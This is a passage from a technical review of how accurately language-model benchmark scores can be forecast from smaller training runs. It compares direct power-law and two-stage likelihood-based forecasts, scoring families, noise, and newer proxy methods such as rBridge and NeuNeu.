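For its main forecasts, the paper uses runs with about 20 training tokens per parameter and fits the power law −log Q = A / C^α to each of twelve benchmarks, after correcting the multiple-choice scores for chance. The fits cover runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the forecasts extend to runs up to 6.7 times larger. The paper lists ten larger runs with this ratio of tokens to parameters, three of them at the maximum size, so each error below is based on about ten models.

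For comparison, they also fitted a broken power law:

Q = a + b·C^(−c₀)·(1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

This curve follows one power law well below the compute level d and another well above it, and f sets how gradual the change is. It has six constants instead of two. These are the errors on the larger runs:

| Family | Benchmark | Power law, MAE | Power law, MRE | Broken power law, MAE | Broken power law, MRE |
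|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked | ARC-Easy | 0.0186 | 2.37% | 0.0555 | 7.00% |
| Ranked | ARC-Challenge | 0.0068 | 1.30% | 0.0155 | 2.86% |
| Ranked | SciQ | 0.0051 | 0.55% | 0.0045 | 0.49% |
| Ranked | PIQA | 0.0151 | 1.86% | 0.0087 | 1.06% |
| Ranked | HellaSwag | 0.0298 | 3.74% | 0.0173 | 2.15% |
| Ranked | Winogrande | 0.0119 | 1.64% | 0.0363 | 4.93% |
| Exact match | WebQS | 0.0166 | 7.28% | 0.0033 | 1.46% |
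| Exact match | TriviaQA | 0.0259 | 6.17% | 0.0424 | 10.13% |
| Borderline | LAMBADA | 0.0258 | 3.45% | 0.0043 | 0.58% |
| Chain of thought | GSM8K | 0.0559 | 9.67% | 0.0807 | 13.90% |
| Code | HumanEval | 0.0171 | 5.11% | 0.0293 | 8.29% |
| Code | LBPP | 0.0154 | 13.43% | 0.0066 | 6.70% |

SciQ contains science questions, Winogrande asks which of two words fits a gap in a sentence, and TriviaQA contains trivia questions.

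Krajewski and colleagues report errors for each benchmark but don't average them by family, so the grouping here is not theirs. The averages below leave out LAMBADA and add a third formula, the power law with an estimated ceiling. Each cell gives the absolute error, then the relative error:

| Family | Benchmarks | Power law | Broken power law | Power law with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked | 6 | 0.015, 1.9% | 0.023, 3.1% | 0.008, 1.1% |
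| Exact match | 2 | 0.021, 6.7% | 0.023, 5.8% | 0.016, 4.1% |
| Chain of thought | 1 | 0.056, 9.7% | 0.081, 13.9% | 0.064, 11.0% |
| Code | 2 | 0.016, 9.3% | 0.018, 7.5% | 0.010, 5.0% |

GSM8K has the largest error under every formula. Ranked classification has the smallest relative error under all three, but its absolute error is only very slightly lower than code's under the simple power law and is higher than code's under the broken power law.

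The fitting method also seems to affect the errors. For seven benchmarks, the estimated ceiling was 1, which reduces the third formula to the simple power law. The errors still differ, apparently because the team fitted the simple law with ordinary least squares and the ceiling version with a method that gives less weight to outliers. With the ceiling version, the error fell from 0.0154 to 0.0070 on LBPP but rose from 0.0559 to 0.0635 on GSM8K. The change on LBPP is several times larger than the gap between the ranked and code averages under the simple law.

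The broken power law's extra constants let it take shapes that make no sense at larger scales. When the team fitted it to all the runs, the curve for GSM8K levelled off at an impossible score of 1.52, and the curve for LBPP rose without limit. The broken power law's forecast for LBPP was still accurate over the short extrapolation tested.

### Where LAMBADA belongs

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The usual scoring program calculates the likelihood of the correct word, as in ranked classification, but gives credit only if that word is the model's most probable continuation. The correct word is therefore compared with the whole vocabulary instead of a few listed options, and the chance level is about zero, as in exact match.

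Under the simple power law, adding LAMBADA to either family raises that family's average absolute error only slightly, from 0.015 to 0.016 for the ranked tests and from 0.021 to 0.023 for the exact-match tests. Under the broken power law, however, counting LAMBADA as exact match lowers the exact-match average from 0.023 to 0.017, the smallest error of any family.

### The ranking depends on the measure of error

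The relative errors mostly reflect how high the scores are, as the earlier comparison of ARC-Easy with LBPP showed. Dividing a benchmark's absolute error by its relative error gives the approximate score of the larger models, which is 0.81 for PIQA and 0.11 for LBPP.

Comparing absolute errors also favours ranked classification, because guessing raises the lowest scores and so narrows the usable range. PIQA scores effectively run from about 0.53 to 1, so a prediction error of 0.015 is about 3% of that range. The same error is only 1.5% of the range on a code test, where scores run from 0 to 1.

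The next table recalculates the simple power law's errors in two other ways. One stretches each ranked test's scale so that chance becomes zero, and the other divides the absolute error by the share of items the larger models got wrong:

| Family | Typical score | Absolute error | Relative error | Absolute error after chance correction | Error relative to failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked | 0.76 | 0.015 | 1.9% | 0.023 | 7% |
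| Exact match | 0.32 | 0.021 | 6.7% | 0.021 | 3% |
| Chain of thought | 0.58 | 0.056 | 9.7% | 0.056 | 13% |
| Code | 0.22 | 0.016 | 9.3% | 0.016 | 2% |

When scores are corrected for chance, ranked classification has a larger prediction error than exact match or code. When error is measured relative to the failure rate, code is the easiest to predict. Only GSM8K keeps the same rank under every measure, as the least predictable.

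### Some scores had further to rise

A score is easier to forecast when it barely changes. If a score rises only from 0.79 to 0.83, even a forecast of no change misses by at most 0.04.

Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a formula with separate terms for parameters N and training tokens D:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

The average absolute error was 0.018 on held-out runs, which were either larger than those in the fit or had 160 tokens per parameter. The paper also gives the constants for a fit to all the runs, so we can calculate how much each score rises between 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, where the main fits stopped, and 4 × 10²² FLOP, about 6.7 times as much compute. The fitted scores rise from 0.79 to 0.83 on PIQA, from 0.30 to 0.41 on HumanEval and from 0.38 to 0.61 on GSM8K.

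| Family | Average rise | Average error as a share of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked | 7 points | 24% |
| Exact match | 11 points | 19% |
| Chain of thought | 23 points | 24% |
| Code | 8 points | 25% |

By this measure, the four families are almost equally predictable. GSM8K's error is large mainly because its score was rising fast. Predictability varies much more within a family than between families. Among the ranked tests, for example, the error is 7% of the rise on ARC-Challenge and 42% on PIQA.

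These shares are rough, because the held-out models are spread over the range rather than all at its end, and because the rise comes from a fitted curve. But they suggest that the steepness of a benchmark's curve at the point of forecasting matters more than the benchmark's family. The steepness may depend partly on the scoring, because small gains on each step of a written solution can add up to a large gain in correct answers. It may also depend on the difficulty of the questions or the math in the training data, and a single chain-of-thought benchmark can't separate these causes.

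### Small tests and large tests

The benchmarks also differ greatly in size. If a model has a true success rate p on questions of a certain kind, its score on n randomly chosen questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The table compares this with the simple power law's error for nine of the benchmarks, using their usual test sizes:

| Benchmark | Items | Standard error, points | Forecast error, points |
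|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| LAMBADA | 5,153 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| Winogrande | 1,267 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| LBPP | 161 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

On both code tests, the forecast error is smaller than the standard error. This is possible because the small and large models answer the same questions. If HumanEval's problems happen to be unusually easy, every model scores higher, and the fitted curve includes that advantage. The standard error describes how much the score would change with a new set of similar problems. Even a perfect forecast of the score on these 164 problems would therefore leave a developer with several points of uncertainty about how well the model will program in general.

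The small difference between the code and ranked averages also means little when one code problem is worth 0.6 points. But on HellaSwag, LAMBADA and GSM8K, the misses are at least four times the standard error, so the curve itself was probably wrong. On HellaSwag, the main reason seems to be the missing ceiling, because adding one reduced the error from 3.0 points to 0.8, but this didn't help on GSM8K.

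Predictability varies by subject even when the scoring is the same. The team tested how well accuracy on each MMLU subject tracked overall MMLU accuracy in their models. A fitted curve explained 99% of the variation for sociology, 40% for college chemistry and none for professional law.

### Forecasts that start after the rise has begun

For the simple power law, Krajewski and colleagues left out scores less than five points above chance, or less than two points (about three problems) on LBPP. The errors therefore measure forecasts made once models have started to succeed, and don't show whether anyone could have predicted when they would start.

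This rule also leaves some benchmarks with a shorter range of data. According to the formula for parameters and tokens, PIQA passes the five-point mark at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, below the smallest runs in the fit, which leaves a 2,000-fold range of compute for fitting its curve. The range is 200-fold for HumanEval, which passes the mark at about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and only 20-fold for GSM8K, which passes it at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The GSM8K forecast then has to extend 6.7 times further. This short range is another reason to expect a larger error on GSM8K, whatever its scoring method.

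The team examined this problem by moving the boundary between the fitting runs and the test runs from 6 × 10¹⁹ to 5 × 10²² FLOP. They counted a forecast as successful if its relative error was below 10%, and for each benchmark they estimated the boundary at which success became more likely than failure. They conclude that forecasts become reliable only above a compute threshold that depends on the task. However, their definition of success is much more lenient on tests with high scores, because a relative error of 10% allows a miss of about 8 points on PIQA but only 1 point on LBPP.

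Training data can determine whether there is a curve to fit. The team trained another series of models on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, with 44 compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Eight benchmarks rose more than ten points above chance, and the power law fitted them well. On math and code, the models stayed at chance. With this training data, math and code would have looked unpredictable, or at least flat, under the same tests and scoring rules. The smooth curves on GSM8K and HumanEval therefore hold only for models trained on enough relevant text.

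### Why another study found mostly irregular curves

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were much less optimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They sorted 46 tasks by how their results changed with scale and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, results got worse, changed direction, were too noisy, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

They took their data from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, who trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. Instead of relating scores to compute, Gadre and colleagues related the error rate on a task, Err, to the loss L on held-out web text:

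Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Here ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the data. The error rate approaches ε when the loss is high and falls faster and faster as the loss decreases.

They used this formula to forecast the error rates of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from runs with a twentieth of its compute. These are the relative errors, as shares of the model's actual error rate:

| Training data | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | OpenBookQA | LAMBADA | Average of 17 tasks |
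|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 79.6% | 16.8% | 15.0% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 25.7% | 8.4% | 14.4% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 82.0% | 1.9% | 16.6% | 2.94% |

ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and OpenBookQA all use ranked classification, and their prediction errors range from 2% to 82%. Prediction errors vary least on LAMBADA, the only test without listed options. Ranked classification scores are therefore not reliably easy to predict, even on benchmarks where Apple's prediction errors were small.

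The forecasts of the average were far more accurate, presumably because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Luck probably also contributed to the 0.05% error, which rose to 10.64% when Gadre and colleagues left a single 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit. Krajewski and colleagues made a similar forecast for the average of ten chance-corrected benchmarks and missed by 0.012, about half their average miss on the individual benchmarks.

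The 39% and the small errors in the Apple study measure different things. Lourie and colleagues looked at the whole curve for every task, including tasks on which all the models scored close to chance. Their 46 tasks include questions from law-school admission tests, which are very hard for models of this size. Krajewski and colleagues chose twelve popular benchmarks and removed the near-chance scores before fitting. Lourie and colleagues would presumably have found a higher share of regular curves if they had kept only the tasks on which scores were already rising.

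### Does irregularity follow the type of scoring?

Gadre and colleagues list how each of the 46 tasks is scored. In 31, the model chooses among listed answers. Another two compare the likelihoods of two versions of a sentence, which is also a form of ranking. The other 13 are close to exact match, because the model must produce a reference continuation and the baseline is zero, as in LAMBADA. None of the tasks involves running generated code or grading a written chain of reasoning.

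Irregular curves aren't confined to exact-match tasks. Even if all 13 exact-match tasks were irregular, the other 15 of the 28 irregular tasks would have to be ranked ones, so at least 15 of the 33 ranked tasks (45%) had irregular curves. Similarly, even if all 13 exact-match tasks were regular, at least 5 of the 18 regular tasks would have to be ranked. The totals don't show which type has the higher share of irregular curves.

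Predictability also varied among tasks of the same type. Among the ranked tasks, scores on ARC-Easy followed the formula well, those on MathQA stayed around chance, and those on CommonsenseQA changed direction. Among the exact-match tasks, scores on a set of questions about computer science algorithms jumped abruptly.

Exact match does slightly better by a different count. Gadre and colleagues based their main average on the 17 tasks where at least one of their 154-million-parameter models scored ten points above chance. These include 8 of the 13 exact-match tasks (62%) but only 9 of the 33 ranked ones (27%), so exact match didn't generally hide small models' progress on these tasks. The ten-point rule is stricter for ranked tests, though, because ten points is a fifth of the usable range on a two-option test and a tenth on a test with a baseline of zero. Many of the ranked tasks are also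 difficult.

Some of the irregularity comes from the tests themselves rather than from the models or scoring families. Two of the tasks have only 32 items each, so one answer changes the score by 3 points, and chance alone could make a curve look noisy. At least some of the experiments also used a version of the scoring program with a wrong answer key for SocialIQA.

### The same task can change category

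Lourie and colleagues also compared these results with those of Magnusson and colleagues, whose study of training datasets shares ten tasks with the earlier one. They put both sets of models on the same axis by measuring loss on C4. Three tasks had clearly different trends in the two studies:

| Task | Models from 2024 | Models from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Changed direction | Improved smoothly |
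| BoolQ | Improved | No visible trend |
| MMLU | Improved | Improved, with a different shape and amount of noise |

All three are ranked tests, so the trend changed without a change in family. The researchers attribute the flat BoolQ curve to the narrower range of losses in the 2025 models. The 2024 study used fewer answer options for CommonsenseQA. The two scoring programs also differed in their prompts, the number of solved examples and whether they compared letters or answer texts.

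Even the choice of text for measuring loss can change the conclusion. On CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, models trained on RedPajama appeared better than models trained on C4 at the same loss on C4's held-out text, but worse at the same loss on computer code. The models' CoQA answers were the same in both comparisons.

### Poorly tuned small models

Training settings can also make curves irregular. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie and colleagues needed 256 combinations of settings to find an accurate loss curve. They found that smaller models are harder to tune. Random settings gave a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable value 7.9% of the time for models with 4 million parameters and 28.1% of the time for models with 134 million.

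With four random attempts, a researcher would therefore have a 28% chance of finding such a setting for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. With 16 attempts, the chances would be 73% and over 99%. If researchers make the same limited effort at every size, the smallest models will tend to score lower than they could. The curve then looks too steep, and a forecast based on it may be too optimistic about large models.

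Lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) towards the end of training reduced the mean squared error of the loss forecasts by 98%, while the method of counting parameters made little difference. These results are about loss, so they don't show how much poor tuning distorts benchmark scores. The distortion would probably be larger on a steep benchmark such as GSM8K than on a flat one, because the same shortfall in training would lower the score by more points.

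Both studies of benchmark scores took some care over tuning. Krajewski and colleagues tuned the learning rate on a small model and carried it over to other sizes with a method designed for that purpose. Gadre and colleagues tuned by trying 435 models at 20 tokens per parameter, but didn't tune again for other ratios. Runs with 5 tokens per parameter didn't fit the trend, and Gadre and colleagues suspect separate tuning might have helped.

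Poor tuning can't explain all the irregularity in the 46 tasks. The same models took every test, so a poorly tuned model should have scored lower on many tasks at once. But ARC-Easy improved smoothly while the algorithm questions jumped, so at least part of that difference must come from the tasks or how they were scored.

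## What should be extrapolated: the score, the loss or the likelihood of a reference answer?

Apple's main forecasts derived the score directly from compute. Many other researchers first predict a smoother quantity, usually the likelihood of the correct answer, and then convert it into a score. This two-stage forecast takes advantage of the regularity of likelihoods, but the conversion needs a second curve, which can also be wrong.

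### From compute to likelihood to score

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, combine the Chinchilla formula with the logistic curve from loss to accuracy:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here, L is the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions, not on ordinary text. The researchers fit both formulas to a "ladder" of small models, then put the large model's N and D into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second.

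Training the ladder's 16 models took about 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, about 1% of the compute for the two target models. One target had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, the forecasts came within two points of both models' accuracy. Errors were larger on other benchmarks, especially where accuracy varied a lot between checkpoints.

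In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta extrapolated much further, to the ARC-Challenge score of its 405-billion-parameter flagship. Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP and found the best model size for each budget. It then fitted a straight line relating compute to the normalised log-likelihood of the correct answer. The flagship took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest of these runs.

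The small models alone would have been a poor basis for the second stage because their likelihoods were so far from the flagship's. Meta therefore added its older Llama 2 models, which had used more training compute than the small models, to help fit the upper part of the S-shaped curve. This assumes that the same likelihood means the same accuracy in both families, although Llama 2 was trained on different data and split text into tokens differently.

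Meta reports that the forecast only slightly underestimated the flagship model's score, but it shows this for only one benchmark, ARC-Challenge, and gives no numerical error. That benchmark may also have been easy to forecast. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on it with option letters, so if Meta used that format, the error of a curve that levels off near 100% could hardly have been large.

### Why the method suits ranked classification

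In ranked classification, the intermediate quantity needs no extra computation, because the scoring program already calculates the likelihood of the correct option and compares it with the likelihoods of the other options to decide the score. Krajewski and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious which quantity to use for exact match and code.

An exact-match question may have several accepted answers, such as "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy", and a model can come to assign a higher probability to one that isn't the reference. In a math problem, the model normally reasons before it answers, so the likelihood of a reference answer such as "54" straight after the question measures a different skill. A programming problem has many working solutions, and a model can get better at solving it without making the reference program more likely.

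Researchers can still try the reference answer. Heineman and colleagues applied the ladder method to 30 benchmarks to forecast the results of a 13-billion-parameter model. These are the relative errors for some of the benchmarks with generated answers:

| Benchmark | Error in the score, by way of the loss | Error in the likelihood itself |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Jeopardy | 3.5% | 18.6% |
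| SQuAD | 7.6% | 27.8% |
| HumanEval | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| MATH | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| MBPP | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| GSM8K | 38.6% | 5.9% |

Jeopardy contains quiz questions, and SQuAD asks for short answers from a passage.

Two-stage forecasts can therefore work for short factual answers. On MBPP and GSM8K, the first stage was much more accurate than the whole forecast, so most of the error came from converting likelihoods into scores. Small models can hardly do these tasks, which leaves few useful points for fitting the second-stage curve.

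The large likelihood errors for Jeopardy and SQuAD are doubtful, because Heineman and colleagues list errors of 0.57% and 2.80% elsewhere in the same paper for what appears to be nearly the same forecast.

### Direct forecasts against two-stage forecasts

Krajewski and colleagues compared both approaches on their own models, again fitting the smaller runs and testing on the larger ones. One two-stage version converted the loss into accuracy with a straight line, the other with a logistic curve. The last column gives the root mean squared error (RMSE) on the runs used for fitting, so a lower value means a closer fit:

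| Method | Relative error of forecast | Absolute error of forecast | RMSE of fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law | 1.96% | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Direct, broken power law | 2.71% | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| Two-stage, straight line | 6.67% | 0.044 | 0.023 |
| Two-stage, logistic | 6.35% | 0.047 | 0.017 |

The direct power law's errors were about a third of the two-stage errors. The errors of both direct methods match the averages of just five ranked tests in Krajewski and colleagues' detailed results: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. These figures can't be averages over all benchmarks, although the paper describes them that way. Over all twelve, the power law's average relative error was 4.72%. The comparison therefore supports direct forecasts only for ranked classification, which is also the family where two-stage forecasts are easiest to make.

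The direct power law may also have done better partly because it had fewer constants to estimate. Its floor and ceiling were fixed in advance, which left two constants to fit. The logistic version also estimated a floor and a ceiling, in addition to the constants of its first stage. A two-stage forecast with the same fixed floor and ceiling would show how much the intermediate step alone worsens the prediction.

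### How errors compound

Krajewski and colleagues blame compounding errors for the poor two-stage forecasts. An error in the predicted loss passes through the second curve, and the slope of that curve determines how much it matters. Suppose accuracy runs from 0.25 to 1, with L₀ = 0.8 and k = −8, and the predicted loss is 0.03 too high:

| Actual loss | Predicted loss | Actual accuracy | Predicted accuracy | Error |
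|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 0.80 | 67.0% | 62.5% | 4.5 points |
| 0.37 | 0.40 | 97.7% | 97.1% | 0.6 points |

The same error in the loss causes about seven times as much error in the predicted score in the middle of the curve as near the top. The second curve also has its own error. The two errors can cancel, but a forecaster can't know in advance whether they will.

The choice of intermediate quantity seems to matter less. In Apple's models, logistic curves relating benchmark accuracy to log-probability, loss or the Brier score all fitted well, and most explained over 95% of the variation. The conversion works within the range of the small models but is hard to extend beyond it.

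### Why a closer fit can forecast worse

The broken power law fitted the smaller runs more closely than the simple power law but forecast the larger runs less accurately. Both two-stage versions fitted worse on average than either direct method, as measured by RMSE, although Krajewski and colleagues write that two-stage models often fit better. Their claim does hold in some cases, such as ARC-Challenge, where the logistic two-stage version fitted better than the broken power law but forecast less accurately.

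As with the estimated ceiling for WebQS, small models often reveal little about the upper end of a curve. Here are two logistic curves, one with a ceiling of 100% and one with a ceiling of 70%. Each step lowers the loss by the same amount:

| Step | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.3% | 26.0% |
| 2 | 28.6% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| 4 | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| 6 (forecast) | 79.8% | 65.4% |

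The curves differ by at most 0.4 points over the first four steps and by 14 points at the sixth. Random variation of about a point in the small models' scores could easily make the wrong curve fit better. Fixing the ceiling in advance prevents this if the chosen ceiling is roughly right.

### Choosing a training dataset

Magnusson and colleagues tested eight ways of choosing between datasets by extrapolating from several model sizes, and compared them with ranking the datasets at one small size. The eight included a direct fit from compute to accuracy and two-stage forecasts with different numbers of constants.

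None of them led to better decisions for the same compute. The 150-million-parameter models ranked about 80% of dataset pairs in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models.

Extrapolation can in principle predict when one dataset will overtake another, but each fitted curve adds its own error. If two datasets differ by two points and each forecast has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of two points, the forecasts put them in the wrong order 24% of the time. Magnusson and colleagues trained all their models on 100 tokens per parameter, so they didn't test whether extrapolation helps more when that ratio varies.

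For code, changing the measure improved predictions far more than fitting curves did. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked datasets by small models' pass rates on HumanEval and MBPP, they did hardly better than guessing. When they used the probability of the reference program instead, they correctly predicted about 80% of the pairwise rankings by the larger models' actual pass rates. The reference program is only one of many solutions, but its likelihood is evidently informative about the others.

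The same change didn't help on GSM8K and MATH, where decisions remained about as accurate as guessing. Accuracy rose above 80% only when the researchers also ranked the large models by likelihood instead of by problems solved. Either the likelihood of a reference answer is a poor predictor of whether a model can solve math problems, or the large models' math scores were too noisy to rank the models reliably.

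### Signal and noise

Heineman and colleagues offer a way to check for noisy scores. They define signal and noise as follows:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation over the last checkpoints / mean score

The signal is the spread of scores among models of similar compute, such as those trained on different datasets. The noise is the variation in score between the final checkpoints of a single run. If the models' scores range from 0.30 to 0.42 and one model's score has a standard deviation of 0.006 between checkpoints, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 20.

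Across benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often small models ranked datasets correctly. For benchmarks with generated answers, the ratio at 1 billion parameters and the share of correct rankings from 150-million-parameter models were:

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, score | Signal-to-noise, likelihood | Same ranking, score | Same ranking, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 27.9 | 61.8 | 68.3% | 85.3% |
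| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |

On GSM8K, the gap between the best and worst datasets was barely larger than the typical variation between checkpoints of one model. No measurement on small models can predict a ranking of datasets that is mostly chance. This supports the second explanation for the math results, that the target was too noisy.

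It doesn't show whether likelihood is a good guide to math ability, because the likelihood columns again seem to report how well likelihoods were predicted, not how well the number of solved problems was predicted. Testing that would require target models large enough to solve a fair share of the problems.

Heineman and colleagues also reduced noise without changing the measure. Averaging the last few checkpoints of the small models lowered the forecast error on 20 of 30 benchmarks. On MMLU, scores from the 16 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios ranked datasets 2.6 points better than scores from all 57. Half of the 20 subjects with the most faulty questions were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, so some of the noise probably came from faulty questions.

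A ranking that is reliable at 1 billion parameters may not hold for a much larger model. When Meta added the GSM8K training problems at the end of pretraining, Llama 3 8B improved by 24.0% on GSM8K, but the gain for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible.

### Using a stronger model's reasoning as the reference

Part of the problem with reference answers may be their style. They are often terse or oddly formatted, unlike the continuous text in pretraining data. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) replaced them with reasoning written by a leading model. Across five benchmarks, this lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's average loss by 74.7%.

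Their method, rBridge, also gives more weight to some tokens than to others:

weighted loss of a token = −ln p(token) × w

Here p is the small model's probability for the token, and w reflects the probability the stronger model gave that part of the text when generating it. The weights are meant to make essential steps count more than layout and phrasing. Because the two models may split words differently, the method assigns the stronger model's probabilities to individual letters, then averages them over each of the small model's tokens. If the stronger model wrote "mod" with probability 0.9 and "ulo" with 0.6, the small model's single token "modulo" gets a weight of 0.75. The method then rescales the weights to run from 0 to 1.

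Koh and colleagues then tested how well measures taken on a 1-billion-parameter model tracked the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Small model's own score | Loss on benchmark's answer | Loss on stronger model's reasoning | rBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.19 | 3.21 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| MATH500 | 1.28 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
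| ARC-Challenge | 7.29 | 7.06 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 1.62 | 12.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.99 | 5.48 | 2.20 | 2.18 |
| HumanEval | 2.89 | 2.11 | 2.04 | 2.03 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the new reference text. The weights only lower the average error from 1.46 to 1.38 points. On HumanEval, even the new text makes little difference, perhaps because its reference programs already resemble the code in pretraining data.

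Koh and colleagues calculated these errors from checkpoints of both models at 15 points in training, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. They fitted a curve to four fifths of the points and tested it on the rest, so the errors don't measure how well the method forecasts a model that hasn't been trained yet. Both models improve during training, so any quantity that changes steadily with the number of tokens should predict well. Without the number of tokens as a predictor, the comparison doesn't show how much the reasoning text adds.

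A second test avoids this problem by changing the dataset. The researchers fitted the relation between a 1-billion- and a 7-billion-parameter model on one dataset, then used it to predict the larger model's scores after training on another. The average error over five benchmarks was 2.5 points, compared with 5.0 points for assuming that the new dataset would give the same scores as the old one. The rBridge predictions also identified the better dataset on all five benchmarks, but the test compared only one pair of datasets.

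Koh and colleagues tested rBridge on ranking the 25 datasets from Magnusson and colleagues. Using models with under 100 million parameters, rBridge ranked 80.8% of dataset pairs correctly and needed at least 100 times less compute than the older measures to reach the same accuracy. The test covered only ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, because harder benchmarks were too noisy at this scale. Writing the reference reasoning for rBridge costs less than $10 per benchmark.

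### Eighty measures instead of one

Patel and colleagues also use an expert solution but measure more than its likelihood. As a model processes the solution, they record ten statistics at each token, including the model's loss, its uncertainty, the rank it gives the expert's token, and whether that token is among its five most probable. Combining these with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 measures. The model only has to process each solution once, without generating any text. Unlike rBridge, this method doesn't need the expert's probabilities, so the expert can be a person or a model that outputs only text.

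They first ranked 18 finished reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. A ranking method that combined all 80 measures had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text and 0.33 for rBridge.

Part of the gap arises because the combined method was trained on benchmark scores and the two losses were not. It was trained on the real scores of a random 60% of the models on four benchmarks, then ranked all 18 models on the other two. A single measure, chosen using the same information, reached 0.54. Models that do well on some reasoning benchmarks tend to do well on others, so ranking the models by their known scores would have been a useful comparison.

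On the 25 datasets, the best measure ranked more than 85% of pairs correctly using about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Ranking by small models' benchmark scores needed about 10,000 times as much compute to match that. But Patel and colleagues chose this measure from the 80 after seeing the results, so luck probably explains part of its accuracy.

Their third test was closer to a forecast. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B and predicted its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 0.024, compared with 0.059 for a curve based on loss and 0.055 for one based on compute.

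The expert-based measure was best on five of the ten benchmarks, with especially large gains on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge. On ARC-Easy its forecast was off by 0.049, compared with 0.001 for the forecast from loss. On OpenBookQA the expert-based forecast was off by 0.069, while the forecast from compute was almost exactly right. The test seems to use the measure's actual value at the final step, which a developer would have to predict first. Patel and colleagues show separately that such measures can follow smooth power laws during training. All these forecasts are for a single 7-billion-parameter model, so they don't show whether the method extrapolates from small models to large ones.

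### Learning to forecast from past runs

Hu and colleagues forecast scores with a small neural network, NeuNeu, instead of a chosen formula. They trained its 19.5 million parameters on 9,504 accuracy curves from 144 training runs on 66 tasks. NeuNeu takes a new run's accuracies from the first 20% of training, along with the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text, and predicts a range of likely scores for the rest of the run.

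NeuNeu's predictions were off by 1.99 points on average, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves based on loss, even though the curves were given the true future loss. But the curves didn't use the new run's early accuracies, which are an obvious predictor of its later ones. A version of NeuNeu that used only the accuracies achieved about 90% of the improvement, and adding the token probabilities produced the rest.

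NeuNeu also worked on tasks and model families it hadn't been trained on, including a model family with a different architecture. Its 80% prediction ranges contained 77.6% of the actual scores, so they were only slightly too narrow. When predicting which of two runs would finish with the higher score, it was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves.

NeuNeu requires a fifth of the compute of the full training run, far more than the 1% required for a ladder of small models. It can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but not whether to start one. Hu and colleagues tested NeuNeu only on classification tasks, so its accuracy on written answers, math solutions and code is unknown.

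### What can be measured for each family

| Family | Quantity | Cost beyond training small models | Kind of prediction tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked | Score | Ordinary scoring | Scores at up to 6.7 times the compute; dataset rankings |
| Ranked | Likelihood of the correct option | None, since scoring already produces it | Scores at up to 3,800 times the compute, on one benchmark; dataset rankings |
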